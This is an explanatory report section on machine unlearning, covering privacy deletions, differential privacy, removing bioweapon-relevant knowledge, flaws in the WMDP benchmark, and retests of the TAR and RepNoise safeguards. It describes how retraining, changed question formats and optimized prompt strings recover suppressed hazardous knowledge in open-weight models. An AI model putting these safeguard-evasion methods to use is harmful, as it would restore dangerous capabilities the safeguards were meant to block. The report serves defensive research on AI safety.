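In one respect this result is more worrying than the one for images, because deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. The effect therefore did not depend on removing the most exposed people first. In another experiment, however, adding more addresses to the data usually made models more likely to reveal those already there, in one case by a factor of more than seven. This suggests that deletions may do the opposite, protecting the remaining people on average while exposing a few of them.

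The evidence is still thin. It covers email addresses added late in training, not personal data scattered through the web text developers first train a model on. The four rounds ended with no addresses extracted, but that result applies only to one set of prompts and one way of generating text. Other prompts might have revealed some.

### Differential privacy as an alternative

*The Privacy Onion Effect* concludes that deleting vulnerable records is unlikely to work as a defense, and contrasts it with training methods that carry a formal guarantee, chiefly differential privacy. The usual method limits how far any one example can shift the parameters at each step, and adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

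Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D) ∈ S]

Here A is the training procedure, D′ is the dataset D with one record added, and S is any set of possible models. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data", the inequality means that the attacker's rate of correct identifications is at most e^ε times the rate of false ones. With ε = 1 and one false identification per 10,000 non-members, the attacker can identify at most about 3 in 10,000 members, compared with 60 in the retrained image models.

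Differential privacy's guarantee holds for any dataset, so other people's deletions cannot undo it. But it weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the bound would allow the attacker to identify about 30 percent of members, far more than the attack identified on models with no protection. The guarantee also covers one record at a time, so someone who appears in many documents gets less protection, which brings back the problem of deciding which data are theirs.

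Strong privacy guarantees usually make a model less accurate. Rare cases make up a large share of many datasets, and a model may have to memorize some of them to get similar ones right. Differential privacy limits this memorization. By comparison, deleting the 5,000 outliers lowered the image models' accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The researchers also considered hiding outliers by adding data. Adding random pictures had not helped, and duplicating a record makes its membership easier to detect, because two copies affect a model more than one does. They left open whether choosing the added data more carefully would work.

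Some researchers argue that a model trained with differential privacy need not unlearn anyone's data, because no individual's data affects it much. The EDPB's opinion allows for this argument, since the board tells authorities to consider such techniques when they judge whether a model is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to anonymous models. But differential privacy does not remove a person's data from the model, and like sharding, it has to be in place before training begins.

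## Removing hazardous knowledge and measuring whether it is gone

Safety researchers want a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon, whichever documents it learned from, whereas privacy and copyright law protect particular people and works. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which came out of a summit in Seoul, says unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as those useful for making explosives, bioweapons and chemical weapons. Cooper and colleagues quote this line as an example of what people expect from unlearning, but they omit the report's caveat, a few sentences later, that unlearning methods often fail to work robustly and can damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

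The official assessment had changed little by February 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, unlearning can make models substantially safer while removing some useful applications, but researchers have struggled to build open-weight models whose safeguards survive deliberate tampering.

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, argue that unlearning in language models is difficult for four reasons. Developers want to delete a concept, but no list of data points defines one. The concept overlaps with knowledge the model needs. The protection has to withstand people who can modify the model. Finally, a model's failure to produce information does not prove that the information is gone.

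### Drawing a line around dangerous knowledge

Cooper and colleagues use high-school chemistry to illustrate the problems of definition and overlap. Someone could work out formulas for toxic molecules from what the course teaches, even if no single lesson contains them. A developer who searched the training data for dangerous documents might therefore find nothing to delete. Deleting all of high-school chemistry might work, but then the model could not help a student with chemistry homework.

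The chemistry example is extreme and does not fit every hazard. Cooper and colleagues accept that some data are dangerous in themselves, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, and a developer may be able to find and delete those. They note that knowing a formula is not enough to make the substance. If the harder steps depend on specialized knowledge that appears in relatively few papers, deleting those papers could hinder an attacker far more than the example suggests.

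Deleting hazardous knowledge from a model also has no effect on what users already know. Someone may have a recipe for a toxic molecule and ask the model to explain the parts they don't understand, or may lack only one detail that is harmless by itself. The problem is sharper for a drug-design model, because its purpose is to lower the expertise that drug discovery requires and it cannot determine by itself which of its molecules are safe.

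Cooper and colleagues warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this hope to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A PC is useful because it can run almost any program, so there is no simple way to stop it from running harmful ones. A toaster cannot be used to design a bioweapon, but it also lacks the PC's range of uses.

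The argument rules out removing all knowledge of X and nothing else, but it leaves open the possibility of a model that is much worse at X and slightly worse at related subjects. Such a model may be good enough for policy, but whether anyone can build one is an empirical question.

### Protection against people who hold the model

Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard. Their developers cannot recall released copies or make users run a filter, so any safeguard has to be in the parameters, where an attacker can alter it.

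Rando and colleagues contrast unlearning research with older research on image classifiers, where the attacker could only make small changes to a picture. That limit was artificial, but it let researchers compare defenses on equal terms. In unlearning research, the attacker can type any prompt and can also retrain or edit the model, which they call an overly strong threat model.

A test that assumes the attacker has the model's parameters is stricter than a closed model needs, unless somebody steals them. Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The threat is realistic for open-weight models, and the same report puts the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models.

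### What a WMDP score can mean

Researchers often use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to check whether dangerous knowledge is gone from a model. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with fewer than 1,300 in biology. Experts wrote questions that relate to weapons but are harmless to publish. One asks which animal researchers used in a study of chronic kidney disease. A high score therefore shows only that a model knows some things a weapon maker might also know, not that it could help build a weapon.

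Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent on average. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 25 percent gives k = 0, and 45 percent gives k ≈ 0.27. These estimates assume that a model without the knowledge guesses at random and that a model with the knowledge shows it in its answers. Either assumption can be wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46 percent on the biology questions.

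A model can also get no credit for a question it could answer correctly. The usual scoring software compares only the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, without checking any written answer. If the model tends to begin with a full sentence, those probabilities may reveal little about its knowledge.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a model whose developers had tried to make it unlearn knowledge useful for bioweapons. The model scored about 25 percent on the biology questions under the standard procedure, but above 45 percent when the researchers changed the question format and evaluated its full answers.

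### Two safeguards, tested again

That model used one of the two safeguards that Qi and colleagues retested, RepNoise and TAR. Both scramble a model's internal representations of harmful material, and their developers claimed that further training could not easily restore that material. Carlini co-authored the study, but its Princeton authors ran all the tests on Llama models, the family both safeguarded models belong to.

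The researchers used only the type of attack that the developers had claimed to resist. Even so, the results depended on seemingly minor details, such as how many times they ran a test, which of two programs they used to run it, and small differences in its settings. The developers' published figures were not false, since they fell within the range of the repeated runs, but a single run could make a weak safeguard look durable.

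An average across attacks could mislead in the same way. TAR's developers had tested it against 28 attacks, but 20 were variations on one approach, and only two were of the most effective kind. The safeguard could therefore have a good average and still fail against an attacker who chose that kind.

TAR's developers later released a second version, after finding that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Changing the question format no longer raised its score. But the new version, like the old one, had lost much that it was supposed to keep, as these results from Qi and colleagues show:

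| Measure | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| Perplexity of answers on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model. The second version's perplexity was high because it often answered basic questions, like "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. Its low WMDP score is therefore ambiguous too, since a model that produces nonsense will probably fail a biology test whether or not the knowledge is still there. Both versions also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, possibly because the new training had overwritten earlier safety training.

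Qi and colleagues doubt that either safeguard removed the information it targeted. They argue that if a model has lost some knowledge, training it on text without that knowledge should not bring it back. Yet both models recovered much of their earlier performance after such training.

They accept that such safeguards may still make attacks harder. They draw a comparison with the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That information is useful to a buyer, and an AI developer could make a similarly limited claim by stating which modifications a safeguard resists and how thoroughly anyone has tested it.

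### Tests that teach the answers

The argument about recovered knowledge has a weakness, because the test itself may teach the model something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. Their model, Phi-1.5, was older than the dataset, so could not have known the answers. They trained it on up to 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its scores rose significantly, although the training questions should not have helped with the others. The questions evidently shared patterns that made the answers easier to guess. Someone who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that it had kept the knowledge.

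Prompts may cause similar trouble. Some tests search automatically for a string of text that, placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. In earlier research, one string of 100 tokens had brought a model to nearly 55 percent on the WMDP biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculated that such a string, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, can carry roughly

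100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

while recording the correct options for 55 percent of 1,300 questions takes about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The string therefore has room for the answers. But the earlier researchers found it using fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how the answers to all the others could have got into it.

The evidence that scoring affects results is more convincing. With a string of this type, a model scored 53.9 percent when the software compared letters, but 26.3 percent when the model had to write out the answer. The string may have mainly improved its choice of letters. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much information a test could add to a model and give results in several formats. They tried only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks, so their results show that the flaws exist but not how many earlier findings are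 affected.

This weakens Qi and colleagues' inference, though it is unclear by how much. Checking it would require a model that had never learned the hazardous material.

### Leaving the text out of training

O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. This is effectively the same as retraining from scratch, except that the developer does it before releasing any model.

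Their filter searched for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest version deleted every document with two or more of these terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

To avoid rewarding tricks like choosing the longest option, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models scored at about chance. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training for up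 to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

The researchers also trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on biological threats did not rise, but scores quickly recovered in models that had learned the material and then received a safeguard to suppress it. In this setting at least, recovery after unrelated training was a sign that the knowledge had survived, as Qi and colleagues argued. The comparison is not conclusive for other tests, since practice on multiple-choice questions might teach a model more about guessing than Wikipedia does.

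Filtering did not solve the problem of separating hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. When they checked whether the models still knew harmless biology, they left out questions on virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the hazardous topics. They found little damage, but their check did not cover the fields where damage was most likely, so a virologist might find the model much less useful.

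The filtered models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it, for example from a web search. A safeguard added after training reduced this, but none of the combinations withstood a test that both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information by searching may not gain much from the model.

The researchers also added false documents about biological threats to the training data, expecting this to make the models even more ignorant, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents should not teach true facts, so the models had probably learned to exploit cues in the questions. Even the cleaned-up tests apparently measured more than knowledge.

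The models were small and not designed to be competitive, so it is uncertain how well filtering would work on a leading model. A more capable model might work out some of what it had not read. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) identifies this ability to reconstruct capabilities as a limit on removing harmful knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that filtering is ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defenses added later, but this is probably the same result, not a second confirmation. The report adds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors, and that filters make mistakes, especially with the web's many languages.

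### Whether imperfect layers are enough

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. Some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from artificial exercises to real security. Others think preventing harmful outputs is comparatively simple, because some answers are never acceptable. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see barely any improvement against the worst attacks.

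They also consider the view that matters most for policy, which is that several imperfect layers of defense may be enough. They agree that such systems have clearly protected users from harmful content, but object that outsiders cannot properly test complicated and secretive defenses, so serious weaknesses may go undiscovered. This is a good reason to open the defenses to inspection, but not much of a reason to leave out a layer that helps.

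Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues give some support to layering safeguards. Filtering combined with a later safeguard resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone, though both failed the combined test. The case for layering is weaker for open-weight models, which have fewer layers of protection.

Work on sturdier unlearning continues. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when someone compresses a model to four bits per parameter, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware. That would make unlearning fragile even without an attacker. The paper proposes a method that performs better, but the evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions, and the paper does not present the method as a complete solution.

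*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists "tamper resistant unlearning" as a research goal, alongside shared filters for training data and screening of synthetic DNA orders. It also prioritizes "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker can do. These would come closer than WMDP to measuring the danger, because they account for what the person already knows.
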